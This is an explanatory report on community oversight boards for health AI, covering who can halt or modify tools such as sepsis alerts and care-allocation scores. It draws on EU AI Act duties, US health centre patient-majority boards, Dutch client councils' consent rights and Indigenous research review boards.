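# Community oversight boards with power to audit, modify or halt health AI: design and track record

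## What a community oversight board is, and who can stop health AI today

A community oversight board for health AI is a standing group of patients, carers and residents that reviews the software a hospital, insurer or health agency uses in their care. Health AI means software that predicts, classifies, writes or recommends in care, insurance or public health, including simple scoring formulas used to decide who gets what. Some civil rights and patient groups, and a few public health researchers, want these boards to have the power to inspect a system, demand changes to it or turn it off, but most lay bodies with any track record could only advise.

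On a community board, lay members from the affected population hold most of the votes. A lay member serves as a patient, carer or resident, not as a clinician, an engineer or an employee of the organisation under review. A hospital committee with one patient on it is therefore not a community board.

An audit is an examination of a system's documents, data and results by people who don't run it. Modifying a system means requiring a change to its inputs, its permitted uses, the workflow around it or its alert threshold, which is the score above which it raises an alarm or recommends action. Halting a system means stopping its use on patients, either temporarily (suspension) or permanently (withdrawal). Staff then use some other procedure, known as fallback care, and if that procedure is worse than the software, the halt can hurt people.

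### Three systems and the people behind them

A sepsis alert is a typical piece of hospital AI. Sepsis is a fast-moving, life-threatening reaction to infection. The software reads vital signs and laboratory results from the electronic record, calculates a score, and notifies a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also produces more false alarms, which staff may learn to ignore.

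A care-allocation score ranks thousands of patients by predicted need, and those near the top get offers of extra help, such as nurse visits or a care coordinator. Patients below the cut-off receive no refusal that they could appeal, even when the ranking is unfair. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that one widely used score understated the needs of Black patients.

The third system is an insurer's claims tool. It reads a bill or a doctor's request for treatment and recommends that the insurer pay, refuse or send the case to a human reviewer. The patient at least sees the result, but often doesn't learn that software helped produce it.

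Each system has a developer, the company or team that builds it, and a deployer, the hospital, insurer or agency that uses it on patients. European law calls the developer a "provider". *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), explains that the provider is mainly responsible for the technical documentation, quality management and first conformity assessment, while the hospital is responsible for safe use. One organisation can be both developer and deployer, as when a hospital's own data team builds its sepsis model. Usually they are separate, so the deployer controls whether the system runs and what staff do with its output, while the developer controls the model itself. A board created by a hospital can act directly on the hospital's decisions, but it can act on the developer's only through the contract between the two or through a regulator.

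### Who holds the off switch

In a hospital, the power to halt an AI tool normally lies with executives or an AI committee they appoint. Some hospitals also name a clinical owner for each tool, such as the head of intensive care for a sepsis alert, who monitors its performance and can ask for its suspension. A nurse or doctor can disregard an alert about one patient, but the software keeps scoring everyone else. The developer can withdraw a product or, if it hosts the software itself, disable it remotely. At an insurer, managers make these decisions.

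Regulators and courts can override all of these people from outside. A regulator can order a product off the market if it falls within the regulator's remit, and a court can forbid its use once somebody with legal standing has sued. Both routes tend to be slow, and a patient who takes one has to persuade an official or a judge. Patients can sometimes refuse AI in their own care, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Some hospitals convene patient panels to discuss AI, but sitting on a panel does not in itself give patients a vote on whether a tool is used.

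The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to stop. Its *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers of "high-risk" systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the developer or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. They must report a serious incident immediately, first to the developer and then to the distributor and the authority.

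An employee or an official must act at every step. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, but only if the system falls under the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The duty does not cover AI that counts as high-risk solely because it is a medical device. Employers must notify workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but Article 26 gives patients no representatives. When Dennstädt and colleagues turned the Act into a ten-step plan for hospitals, they divided its duties among IT, legal, clinical and ethics departments.

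None of these duties binds a deployer yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including medical devices. (Older guidance, including the hospital plan by Dennstädt and colleagues, gives August 2026.) The three systems fare differently under these rules:

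- **The sepsis alert** will probably fall under the 2028 date. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, explains that a medical device with AI counts as high-risk if it needs an outside conformity assessment, and that the vast majority do. A pending revision of EU device law could still narrow the Act's hold on such products.
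- **The care-allocation score** depends on who uses it and how. Annex III covers systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public services, including health care, for a public authority. In its examples, the European Commission leaves out a tool that merely identifies people in need of preventive care, as long as nobody uses the output to prioritise, exclude or otherwise influence access. A score that decides who gets the extra nurse visits does influence access, so a public body that relies on one would have trouble claiming the exception.
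- **The claims tool** is the least certain. The Annex III wording in Statewatch's *Annex I* names risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but does not name claims handling. A tool that grants or reduces benefits on behalf of a public authority could come in through the public services clause. For a private insurer the position is unclear.

Even after those dates, the rules may not cover many systems. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in service when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. While the amendment was still under negotiation, Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky called the exemption "a loophole" and feared that companies would rush risky products to market before the deadline (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*).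 If a private hospital buys a sepsis alert in 2027 and its design never changes significantly, the hospital might never have the duty to suspend it, although medical device law would still apply to the product.

The United States has no equivalent general duty. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device and can order the recall of a dangerous one. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed from that category software for the administrative support of a health care facility, such as software for claims processing, benefit eligibility decisions and population health management. Care-allocation scores and claims tools will therefore often fall outside the FDA's authority. A sepsis alert may fall within it, depending on what the software does and how far a clinician can check the basis of its recommendation.

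Professional guidance covers part of the gap. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership body of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. They advise hospitals to set up formal governance, assess tools for risk and bias, monitor them after launch and report safety events. The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital that follows all of it still decides who sits on its governing body and whether any patient there can vote.

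### From being told to being in control

Arguments about "community power" over AI often run together four quite different positions, and the sepsis alert is a convenient way to separate them.

At the lowest step, the hospital tells patients that the alert exists and perhaps publishes its subgroup performance, meaning how well it works for particular groups, such as an age or ethnic group. The next step up is advisory power, the right to give an opinion. A panel with advisory power can tell the hospital that the alert misses too many older patients, but the hospital doesn't have to act on it.

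A consent right is stronger because it makes a decision invalid until the board agrees or a tribunal overrides the board's refusal. If the hospital needs the board's consent to introduce the alert, a refusal keeps the alert off the wards. With control, the board can order a new alert threshold or a halt without waiting for the hospital to propose anything.

The difference between consent and control matters most for software already in use. A right of consent that covers only the launch ends once the board approves. Suppose a hospital's alert gets worse two years later because the hospital has changed its laboratory equipment or begun to serve a different population. The board then has nothing to refuse, because the hospital is not proposing anything new. To act, the board needs either the power to halt the software or an approval that expires and must be renewed. Writers on health AI use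 "veto" for both refusing a launch and shutting software down afterwards.

Votes inside the board also matter. A board may hold a full consent right over the hospital, but if its ten clinicians and engineers always outvote its two lay members, the patients on the board have roughly the influence of advisers.

### How a reported wish became a "community veto"

The best-known American proposal comes from *Building a Healthier Future*, a white paper by the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and the French drug company Sanofi. Its chapter on how pharmaceutical companies should approach AI reports that decisions about AI should not rest with experts alone and that community voices need "real authority to raise concerns or even shut down a system". It adds that community members want to know who has the power to deactivate a system. The white paper cites an internal report for these views, written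 by a research team at Dell Medical School in Texas as part of a project on AI for detecting skin cancer. The passage describes what people in and around that project wanted, but sets out no procedure for providing it.

The white paper's formal recommendations come in a later chapter and are milder. The NAACP task force asks health systems to form an "AI Ethics and Equity Review Board" of clinicians, data scientists and community representatives, which would review and approve every AI system before deployment. This is more than advice, since a system without approval would presumably not go live. But the task force does not set a number of community seats or require a community majority, and it gives the board no power to halt a system after deployment. After launch, compliance teams and data scientists would audit systems continuously and publish an annual equity report. On the scale above,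 the board as a whole would hold a consent right at launch, and the community members' share of that right would depend on how many seats they had.

The NAACP's press release announcing the white paper on 11 December 2025 mentioned community representation and audits after deployment but no power to shut anything down (NAACP, 2025). A month later, the trade press article *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (DHInsights, 2026) said the NAACP was calling for "community veto power", and described community advisory boards with authority to pause or shut down systems as one of the framework's most striking recommendations. The article seems to merge separate parts of the white paper. The community advisory boards appear in the pharmaceutical chapter, where they would receive quarterly report cards on AI performance. The shutdown power is part of the wish reported in the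 same chapter, and the body in the formal framework is the review board.

The NAACP has not since moved towards a veto. Its shorter policy paper for federal, state and local policymakers, *Building a Healthier Future* (June 2026), asks for federal money for participatory design, including patient advisory groups. It also asks for regular audits of AI tools used in Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes, with results open to patients. It proposes a national system for reporting AI incidents and a right for patients to opt out of non-essential AI "where appropriate", but no community board or collective power to halt AI. Patients would be better informed and more often consulted, but the people who now make decisions about these tools would continue to make them.

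In March 2026, Kakraba, Agyemang and Srivastav made an outright case for binding community power in *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health*. They write mainly about countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America whose patients supply data for models that foreign companies own. They argue that the usual ethical frameworks try to make a model less biased but don't address who owns it or who benefits, and that consultation has the same weakness because the people consulted have no binding power. The paper proposes giving communities "veto authority" in three situations. A community could block a deployment unless its backers could show that it strengthens local control over health knowledge. It could demand retraining, or reject the system, when the outputs conflict with what the community knows from experience. It would also have legal standing to halt a system that risks turning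 health data into a tool of surveillance. In the terms used above, these powers cover consent, modification and halting.

Kakraba and colleagues' argument is strongest on incentives, because a developer or deployer that can ignore an objection has less reason to look for the problem behind it. The argument is weaker on the harm a wrong veto could do. They cite an AI assistant for clinicians in Kenya, which they credit with 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across nearly 40,000 patient encounters, but they object that Kenya's health system gained no ownership of the model or control over it. That may be a fair complaint, but under their first test a community could block such a tool on those grounds alone, and patients would then go back to care with more errors. The second test has a similar problem, since an output that contradicts local experience may be wrong or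 may be the reason to use the software. Kakraba and colleagues do not discuss what care patients would receive if a tool were blocked, or settle who would cast the community's vote.

They say that precedents exist, including the data access committees through which Indigenous peoples govern the use of information about themselves. These are precedents for binding community authority over data. A committee deciding whether researchers may use a dataset can take weeks, and patient care doesn't change while it deliberates, but a board that halts a sepsis alert has to decide quickly, on technical evidence, while patients are on the ward. Neither the NAACP's papers nor the article by Kakraba and colleagues names a working board with a lay majority and the power to halt a health AI system.

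## Who sits on the board and who chooses them

Kakraba and colleagues left open who would cast a community's vote. Any real board has to settle that first, because whoever appoints and removes its members can usually make it friendlier within a few years, whatever its formal powers. There are five main ways to fill the seats.

| Method | Who can remove a member | Whom it tends to leave out | How the deployer can influence it |
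|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment by the deployer | The deployer, openly or by not renewing a term | Critics, and people with no contacts in the hospital | It picks the members |
| Election by patients | Voters at the next election | People too ill or busy to stand or vote; small groups that lose every ballot | It holds the patient list and may run the ballot |
| Nomination by community organisations | The organisation that nominated the member | Patients who belong to no organisation | It chooses which organisations to invite, and may fund some of them |
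| Lottery | Usually nobody before the term ends, except for misconduct | People who can't afford to accept the invitation | It defines the pool and writes the briefing papers |
| Appointment by a tribal or local government | The government that made the appointment | Opponents of those in office; patients who live elsewhere | It can lobby the government, or may belong to it |

Most of the evidence on the first method comes from research ethics committees, which must approve a study on human subjects before it starts and so hold a consent right. Universities and hospitals generally pick the members of their own committees, which Americans call institutional review boards. For *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, Klitzman interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members between 2007 and 2009. Their boards seemed to find community members by word of mouth, and often ended up with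 retired professionals. One woman who had been a board's administrator and then its chair stayed on as a community member while she managed the office of a research company whose studies the board reviewed. Nicholls, Taylor and colleagues note in *A Cross Sectional Survey of Recruitment Practices, Supports, and Perceived Roles* that no guidance or policy covers the selection of such members.

Before Britain's National Health Service (NHS), subscribers to a charitable hospital could elect members of its managing committee, and *Voluntarism as Resistance to State Control* describes a committee seat as a source of status for the middle classes. Workers, some 10 million of them at the peak, paid small weekly contributions through schemes whose own committees sent representatives to hospital boards. In both cases the voters were the people who paid. A health AI board would have to define its voters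 some other way. That is easy enough for an insurer with a membership list, but much harder for a sepsis alert, because people can't know in advance that they will get sepsis.

When organisations nominate board members, someone still has to choose the organisations. An interviewee from one review board told Klitzman that the board had relied on an American Indian representative who turned out not to know much about the culture. The interviewee also warned that researchers get a bad name in a community when they ally with the wrong gatekeeper.

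A lottery is the hardest selection method for a deployer to rig. For an Australian citizens' jury on health AI in 2023, the Sortition Foundation sent out random invitations and then selected 30 adults to match the population by gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. A small board would also need reserved seats, because a lottery alone could easily leave out minority groups. If a group makes up 10% of patients, a plain lottery for six patient seats would leave it with no members 53% of the time, compared with 4% for 30 seats.

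Appointment by a government works best when the government is independent of the hospital, because a county that owns the hospital and appoints the board is choosing its own overseers.

Combining selection methods seems safer than using any single one. If a lottery fills three of the six patient seats and community organisations fill the other three, nobody can control the patient majority by winning over one appointing body.

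### How a majority disappears

Suppose a board has 11 seats, 6 for patients and 5 for clinicians, engineers and managers, and a quorum of 6. If three patients miss a meeting, the remaining eight members still meet the quorum, and the professionals can win a contested vote 5 to 3. Patients are also the members most likely to be too ill to attend, or to lose a shift at work by coming.

A higher quorum doesn't solve this. With a quorum of 9, four patients and five professionals can still meet, and the patients can be outvoted 5 to 4. With a quorum of 10, one patient's absence can produce a tie. The rule has to count patients separately: *a vote is valid only if at least four patients take part and they outnumber all other voters.* With only three patients present, the board can hold a discussion but not a valid vote. If four patients and all five professionals attend, two professionals sit out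 the vote, which gives the patients a 4 to 3 majority. These two are chosen by lot so that the chair can't pick them. The rule sets no minimum for professionals, because they could then block a decision by not attending.

The drawback is that absences can now prevent the board from acting, and a faulty sepsis alert would then keep running. A deployer could exploit this by scheduling meetings when the patient members are at work. Naming deputies for these members and letting them control the meeting calendar would reduce the risk.

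### Health centres with a patient majority

In the United States, patients hold most of the votes on the boards of federally qualified health centres, which receive federal money to provide primary care regardless of a patient's ability to pay. According to *Reviving public provisioning in US health care*, these centres serve more than 30 million people. Their boards can make decisions, unlike the advisory panels that hospitals usually convene, but this power concerns primary care in general and was not designed for AI.

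The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) funds and inspects health centres. It requires each centre to have a board of 9 to 25 voting members. At least 51% of them must be patients who have used the centre in the past 24 months. The board chooses and removes its own members. An outside organisation may appoint some members, but not the chair or a majority, and it may remove only those it appointed. Centres run by tribes and certain Indian organisations are exempt from these rules.

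The board approves the annual budget, services, sites and opening hours, as well as the selection and, if necessary, dismissal of the chief executive. HRSA lets nobody else veto these decisions, except that public agencies may keep control of general financial and personnel policies. But the 51% rule applies to seats, not attendance. Each centre sets its own quorum within state law, so a centre could face the 5 to 3 problem.

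The chief executive also takes part in recruitment. The National Association of Community Health Centers (NACHC, 2026) advises these centres to have the chief executive comment on recruitment, join conversations with prospective members and sit on the governance committee without a vote. This may be sensible management, but it also means that the person the board is supposed to supervise meets the candidates before the board votes on them.

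Brad Wright, a health policy researcher, has done much of the research on who sits on these boards. *Who governs federally qualified health centers?* (Wright, 2013) used four years of HRSA data to sort board members into non-patients, patients who resembled the centre's typical patient, and patients who did not. Only a minority of all members were typical patients. Interviews with 30 board members confirmed large social and economic gaps between the patients on the boards and the centres' other patients. HRSA's inspectors compare patient members with the centre's patients by race, ethnicity and sex, but not by income, so a centre can pass inspection with a board of well-off patients.

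Wright (2015), in *Do patients have a voice?*, found that typical patients who did get a seat on the board were significantly less likely than other members to chair it or sit on its executive committee, the small group that largely sets the agenda.

The executive committee also matters for what the centres do. *Consumer governance and the provision of enabling services* (Wright, 2012) used centre data from 2002 to 2007 to study non-medical help in reaching care, which insurers don't usually pay for. A higher share of patients on the board had no effect on the range of this help. A higher share of typical patients on the executive committee went with a significantly wider range, although the amount of help did not change. *When patients govern* (Wright and Ricketts) found that the share of uninsured patients determined how much unpaid care a centre gave relative to its federal grant, and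 that patient governance made almost no difference apart from a small executive committee effect. Patient governance may weaken finances slightly, as centres with more typical patients on the board tended to have lower operating margins, but the association faded where patients also sat on the executive committee.

These results can't show whether patient majorities matter, because the law requires them and nearly every centre had one. Wright was mostly comparing boards that had just over half patients with boards that had more. Testing the effect of a majority would require similar clinics without patient control. The data are also about 20 years old, and centres that choose to put poor patients on their executive committees may differ in other ways that widen their services.

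Interviews may help explain why the effects are small. For *Mission, Margin, and the Role of Consumer Governance in Decision-Making*, Wright and Martin (2014) interviewed 30 board members from 16 centres in 14 states. Members valued the patients on their boards for their knowledge of service quality and local needs, but some complained that the patients lacked professional skills and objectivity. Executive directors and staff appeared to have more influence than the boards.

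Health centre boards could probably govern AI already, because they adopt operating policies and approve the budget. A board could adopt a policy requiring its vote before any AI tool is introduced or kept in use. Whether any board has done so is unclear, and current advice does not recommend it. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a roadmap for New York health centres, recommends an AI governance lead, a cross-functional committee, a way to override decisions and clear criteria for retiring a tool. It includes transparency and a feedback channel for patients, but no role for the patient-majority board. Health centres that followed it would have much the same staff-led arrangement as any hospital, even though their patients hold legal control.

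### Lay members among scientists

Research ethics committees have real power, and their lay members can vote but are heavily outnumbered. *Research ethics committees in the regulation of clinical research* compares the rules around 2010. England reserved a third of the seats for lay members, Finland at least two seats, and Canada one for a community representative. The United States required at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution, but the same person could fill both roles.

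*The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (Lidz, Simon and colleagues, 2012) is the best record of what community members do in board meetings. It draws on recordings of 17 meetings at large American medical research centres. Community members rarely served as the primary reviewer, who leads discussion of a study, and they were less active than their colleagues as second or third reviewers. They played a markedly greater part on studies where they had no assigned role. They tended to raise confidentiality and what the consent form told participants, and seemed to offer a non-scientist's view more than to represent a community.

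Lay members often focus on consent forms. In *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, a survey at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, nearly three-quarters of the non-scientists called the forms their primary duty. A chair told Klitzman that his committee gave community members' opinions extra weight and would postpone a study if its form was unclear. For the rest of a protocol, lay members often rely on the scientists. A health AI board could easily end up dividing its work the same way, with patients editing the leaflet about a sepsis alert while engineers choose the alert's threshold.

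Lack of education doesn't fully explain the deference. Klitzman cites a survey by Sengupta and Lo of 32 lay members from 11 boards. They had served an average of 8.4 years and 72% had advanced degrees, yet 88% had at times felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists, and 78% wanted more training. The trade newsletter article *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect* reports that Sengupta put much of the responsibility on whoever chairs the meeting. By contrast, *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* notes that non-scientists at the NIH felt that their colleagues listened to them.

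*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies and found very little on whether membership changes decisions. One study it discusses compared non-scientists on ethics committees with members of community advisory boards. The non-scientists saw themselves as lacking expertise, while the advisory board members saw themselves as experts on their own community. The advisory board members had a clearer job but less power. A health AI board could probably give its lay members both a clear job and a vote, for example by making them lead reviewers on how many false alarms are acceptable for one earlier diagnosis.

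### Can lay people judge health AI?

Patients can't assess much of the technical work behind a statistical model, which is the usual objection to including them. Few lay members could tell whether a developer tested its sepsis alert on the right patients, or whether a gap in performance between subgroups is real or due to chance. But professional committees have a similar problem. Tumilty and colleagues found that ethics committees reported gaps in their own expertise in fields such as data science, and that outside experts helped when committees called on them.

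Citizens' juries give lay people time and expert help before asking for their view, and at least two have dealt with health AI. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, ran two juries in Britain, each with 18 members who met for five days. Jurors compared hypothetical systems that were more accurate with others that explained their results better. They preferred accuracy in health scenarios, such as the diagnosis of stroke, but gave explanation equal or greater weight in scenarios outside health. This suggests that they understood the choice, because they considered the consequences of a wrong answer in each setting instead of demanding explanations everywhere.

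*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes the Australian jury, whose 30 members worked for 18 days, mostly online. They received a handbook and recorded talks, and questioned four experts. They recommended an independently governed charter for health AI, and their recommendations also covered bias, clinical training, technical standards and evaluation.

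Both juries could only advise, and neither asked jurors to read an audit of a working product or to halt one during patient care. They also gave jurors a lot of time. Five full days is about as much as a board that meets for three hours a month gets in a year. The juries are therefore evidence for letting patients make value judgements, such as which errors matter most and how much uncertainty is tolerable, provided that someone competent has tested the product and explains the results. They are much weaker evidence for a board that works without expert staff.

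Not all patients want control. Participants in *Who represents me?*, a study of hospital patient and family councils, did not appear to demand or expect it, although a minority worried that the councils were "window dressing".

### Pay, training, terms and staff

Unpaid seats go to people who can afford them. Health centres may use their federal grant to cover board members' expenses, such as transport and childcare, but may generally replace lost wages only for members with a family income below $10,000 a year, or below $7,000 if they are single. A full-time worker on the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour earns about $15,000, too much to qualify. Centres funded solely to serve migrant farm workers have no such ceiling. These limits can do little to close the gap that Wright found. Ethics committees are little better. Around 2010, members in England received only the cost of a stand-in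 at work, and American members usually received modest sums. Oakland's privacy commissioners are also volunteers.

Paying patients properly would not cost much. If six members each spend eight hours a month on reading and meetings, at $30 an hour, the bill comes to $17,280 a year. One full-time analyst would cost several times as much. (These are illustrative figures, not the budget of an existing board.)

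Training seems to work best as supervised practice. CARE-Q (2025), a training model for community reviewers of research, starts with one-to-one sessions with an administrator. The group then reviews a practice study, with an experienced reviewer as mentor, before it takes on a real one. In *Patients' roles in governance of learning*, a study of 16 health systems, many interviewees described patients' roles as only consultative, but one patient had received the same training as a manager and worked with senior staff as a partner.

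Terms of office have to be long enough for members to learn the work. Brigham Young University appoints its review board members for three years and extends their terms on request, according to BYU's *IRB Members*. On a health AI board, a deployer that controlled extensions could quietly drop its critics. A fixed term of perhaps four years, with staggered end dates, prevents this and keeps some experienced members on the board.

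The conflict-of-interest rules for health centre boards can miss financial ties to AI companies. Employees and their close relatives can't serve, and no more than half of the non-patient members may get over 10% of their income from the health care industry. But each centre defines that industry itself, and the income limit doesn't apply to patient members. A patient who works for the company that sells the centre its AI could therefore count towards the patient majority, unless another rule prevents it. A health AI board would do better to bar anyone with a financial tie to the developer or its competitors, whether or not they are patients.

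The staff may matter more than any of this, given how much influence Wright and Martin found staff to have. A health centre board judges the centre's performance largely on reports from management. A health AI board that relied on such reports would be weaker still, because its members could rarely check a technical report against their own experience of care. It needs at least an analyst and access to a lawyer, and the board itself must be able to hire and dismiss both. If the hospital's data team builds the sepsis alert and also prepares the board's papers, the patients on the board will see only the results that team chooses to show them.

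## Where a board's authority comes from

A board with a patient majority and its own analyst still cannot force a hospital to stop using a sepsis alert if the hospital may lawfully ignore its vote. Six kinds of authority can make the vote binding. They differ in who can revoke the board's power and in the consequences for a deployer that disobeys.

| Source of authority | Who can revoke it | Who enforces it | What a disobedient deployer faces |
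|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital bylaws | The hospital's governing board | The same governing board | Usually nothing from outside |
| Contract | The parties together, or either one when the term ends | A court, once a party sues | Damages or an order to comply |
| Condition of funding or accreditation | The funder or accreditor | The funder or accreditor | Loss of money or accreditation |
| Statute | The legislature | Tribunals, courts or an inspectorate | A void decision, a court order or a penalty |
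| Control of data | Whoever holds the data, or a court that orders its release | The data holder, by cutting off access | Loss of new data, but not of copies already made |
| Sovereignty of an Indigenous nation | The nation's government; in the United States, Congress can also limit it | The nation's courts and officials | Loss of a permit, a fine or exclusion from the nation's land |

### Bylaws, contracts and conditions on money

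Bylaws are the quickest way to give a community board authority. A hospital's governing board could vote at a single meeting to require the community board's consent before any AI tool runs, but it could repeal the rule just as quickly. While the rule is in force, a manager who ignores it is disobeying the hospital. If the governing board wants to use a tool without that consent, however, patients will rarely have legal standing to enforce the bylaw.

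A contract binds the hospital for a fixed term. The community board has to be a legal entity, or find a charity or association to sign for it, because otherwise no one can sue if the hospital breaks its promise. The hospital's contract with the developer can also require the developer to give the board test results, change an alert threshold on request and disable the software within hours. That contract should specify who pays the rest of the licence fee after a halt, because the hospital's managers have a financial reason to resist one if the hospital still owes the full amount. Even a well-written contract is slow to enforce, and a court may award money and leave the software running.

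Funding conditions can reach many institutions at once. Health centre boards have patient majorities because federal grants require them. But a funder that withdraws its money may close the clinic it meant to improve, so funders usually negotiate first. The community board can't make them act. Accreditors are in a similar position.

### The consent right of Dutch client councils

The Netherlands has required care institutions to have client councils since 1996. A client council represents the people in an institution's care, and on some subjects the institution can't act without its agreement. Wettenbank's *Wet medezeggenschap cliënten zorginstellingen 2018* is the official text of the current law, usually called the Wmcz 2018, which took effect in July 2020. It applies to most institutions where more than ten people provide care, including hospitals, with a threshold of 25 for some outpatient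 services. An institution needs the council's consent for decisions on:

- the rules for client participation, the complaints procedure and other rules that apply to clients
- the job profile of the complaints officer
- the procedure for drawing up and discussing care plans
- general policy on quality, safety and hygiene
- general policy on admitting people to care and ending their care
- general policy on food, spiritual care, recreation and social support, where clients can stay day and night
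- the support plan for clients and the layout of care rooms when a long-stay institution moves or carries out major building work
- the choice of independent advisers for the council

The council can only advise on mergers, budgets and important changes to how care is organised. The institution must discuss any disagreement with the council at least once, if reasonably possible, and give written reasons for departing from its advice.

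If the council refuses consent, the institution can ask a three-member commission for permission to go ahead. The institution and the council each choose one member, and those two choose the third, although many institutions use a national commission instead. The commission may give permission only if the council's refusal was unreasonable or if weighty reasons require the decision. In *Wet en werking*, an evaluation of the law for the Dutch health ministry, Hofman, Kubben and colleagues (2025) explain that commissions used to ask whether the institution could reasonably depart from the council's advice. Commissions now ask whether the council could reasonably refuse, which strengthens the council's position.

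If an institution goes ahead with neither consent nor permission, the council can void the decision by objecting in writing within a month. The month starts when the institution announces the decision or, if it makes no announcement, when the council notices that staff are carrying it out, so a hospital gains little by installing software quietly. Either side can appeal a commission's ruling to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which can order the institution to do something or to stop. If nobody appeals and the institution ignores the ruling, the council must wait for the three-month appeal period to end before asking the Chamber to enforce it, and a faulty sepsis alert would keep running during that time.

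The Dutch law also gives councils some power over software already in use, where there is no new proposal for them to refuse. A council may give unsolicited written advice, and if the subject is on the consent list and the institution declines to follow the advice, the council can ask the commission to order it to comply. These cases are harder for a council to win than disputes over its refusal of a new proposal. That refusal stands unless it was unreasonable or weighty reasons override it, but an institution can keep an existing practice if it acted reasonably in rejecting the council's advice.

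Many institutions don't have the council that the law requires. Of the 4,305 providers outside youth care that published accounts for 2023, 59% had no council. Most of these had no duty to set one up, but about 330 of them (13%) said they did have that duty. A trade association told Hofman and colleagues that some small institutions split themselves up to stay below the threshold. The health inspectorate checks whether a required council exists, but the council has to defend its right of consent itself.

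In the evaluation's survey, 81% of respondents said their council had used the consent right in the previous four years. Using the right includes giving consent, so the figure doesn't measure how often councils refused. Where councils could only advise, 38% of respondents said the council's advice never or rarely changed a decision. Only 37% thought clients had gained influence under the new law, and 33% saw no difference. Trade bodies and umbrella organisations sent out the questionnaire, so active councils are probably overrepresented.

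Few disputes reach a court. The Enterprise Chamber has received eight appeals under the law since 2020, and three requests from councils for an inquiry into mismanagement. Several of the disputes before the national commission concerned the division of work between local and central councils. The numbers may be low partly because the parties compromise, but some respondents feared that an inquiry would damage relations with managers. One said that the organisation had shared less information since the council gave unrequested advice. Cost may also deter councils, because the institution doesn't have to pay for a council's lawyer before the commission unless it has agreed to.

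### Would a Dutch hospital need consent to buy AI?

The Dutch law doesn't mention AI, so whether a tool needs consent depends on how a commission would read the list. The care-allocation score is the most likely to need it, because if an institution uses the score to decide who receives a service, the score arguably forms part of general policy on admission to care.

It is less certain whether a sepsis alert falls within the list. The council could argue that an alert on every ward amounts to general policy on safety. The hospital could answer that it is buying one product under an existing safety policy, or at most changing the organisation of care, which requires only advice. Respondents to the evaluation were already unsure what "general policy" covers. An insurer's claims tool would almost certainly fall outside the list, because the law covers organisations that provide care.

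Councils may do better to ask for a general policy on AI than to contest each purchase. A hospital-wide AI safety policy would clearly be among the decisions that need the council's consent, and the council could consent only if the policy requires a council vote on every new tool. It is unclear whether any council has done this.

### Research boards of Indigenous nations

An Indigenous nation governs its own land and can decide who does research there. In the United States, several tribes have used this power to set up research review boards, and the Navajo Nation's is among the best documented. Becenti-Pigman's *Message from Chair* describes the board as an independent body, formed in March 1996, that exercises the nation's sovereign right to control all research within its boundaries. It is also the review board for the Navajo Area of the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that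 provides health care to Native Americans.

The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board's *Procedural Guidelines for Principal Investigators* divide its oversight of a study into twelve phases. A researcher first obtains supporting resolutions from local communities, schools or health facilities, and a letter from a tribal programme that will receive the results. Staff then screen the application, and the board has two weeks to read it. The researcher presents the study in ten minutes and takes questions, then the members deliberate in private. They can also consult an outside expert and postpone the decision.

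A permit lasts one year, during which the researcher reports every quarter and appears before the board whenever the study needs to change. To continue beyond the approved period, the researcher must apply sixty days before it ends. In the later phases, the board discusses the findings with the partner programme before it approves a final report. The researcher gives the data to the Navajo Nation, presents the results to the communities that supported the study, and needs the board's approval to publish.

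An expiring approval of this kind would suit a sepsis alert, because the hospital would have to show every year that the alert still worked. The Navajo board can also act before a permit runs out. Under the research code as first enacted in 1995, it may withdraw a permit when changed conditions make a project unviable, and may ask the Navajo courts for an injunction. The code set the maximum civil penalty at $5,000, so losing access to patients and data would hurt a large company far more than a fine.

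The Tohono O'odham Nation's *Research Code* (2013) gives its board even stronger powers. The board can revoke a permit for good cause, and no court may review its decisions. If researchers break the code, the nation can expel them from its land, and its courts can order them to stop, pay penalties and hand over their work. But the nation's chairperson can remove a board member without giving a reason if a majority of the Legislative Council agrees. Other tribes leave the final decision with their elected leaders. On the Colorado River Indian Reservation, the ethics board makes a recommendation, and the Tribal Council decides whether a study may go ahead.

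Members of these tribal boards answer to their nation, which is a different safeguard from a lay majority. The boards are not community boards in the sense used here, because patients without professional expertise need not hold most of the seats. The 1995 Navajo code required at least two physicians but only one community representative on a board of 15. Four of the five Tohono O'odham seats go to people with experience in culture, health care, academia or care of the elderly.

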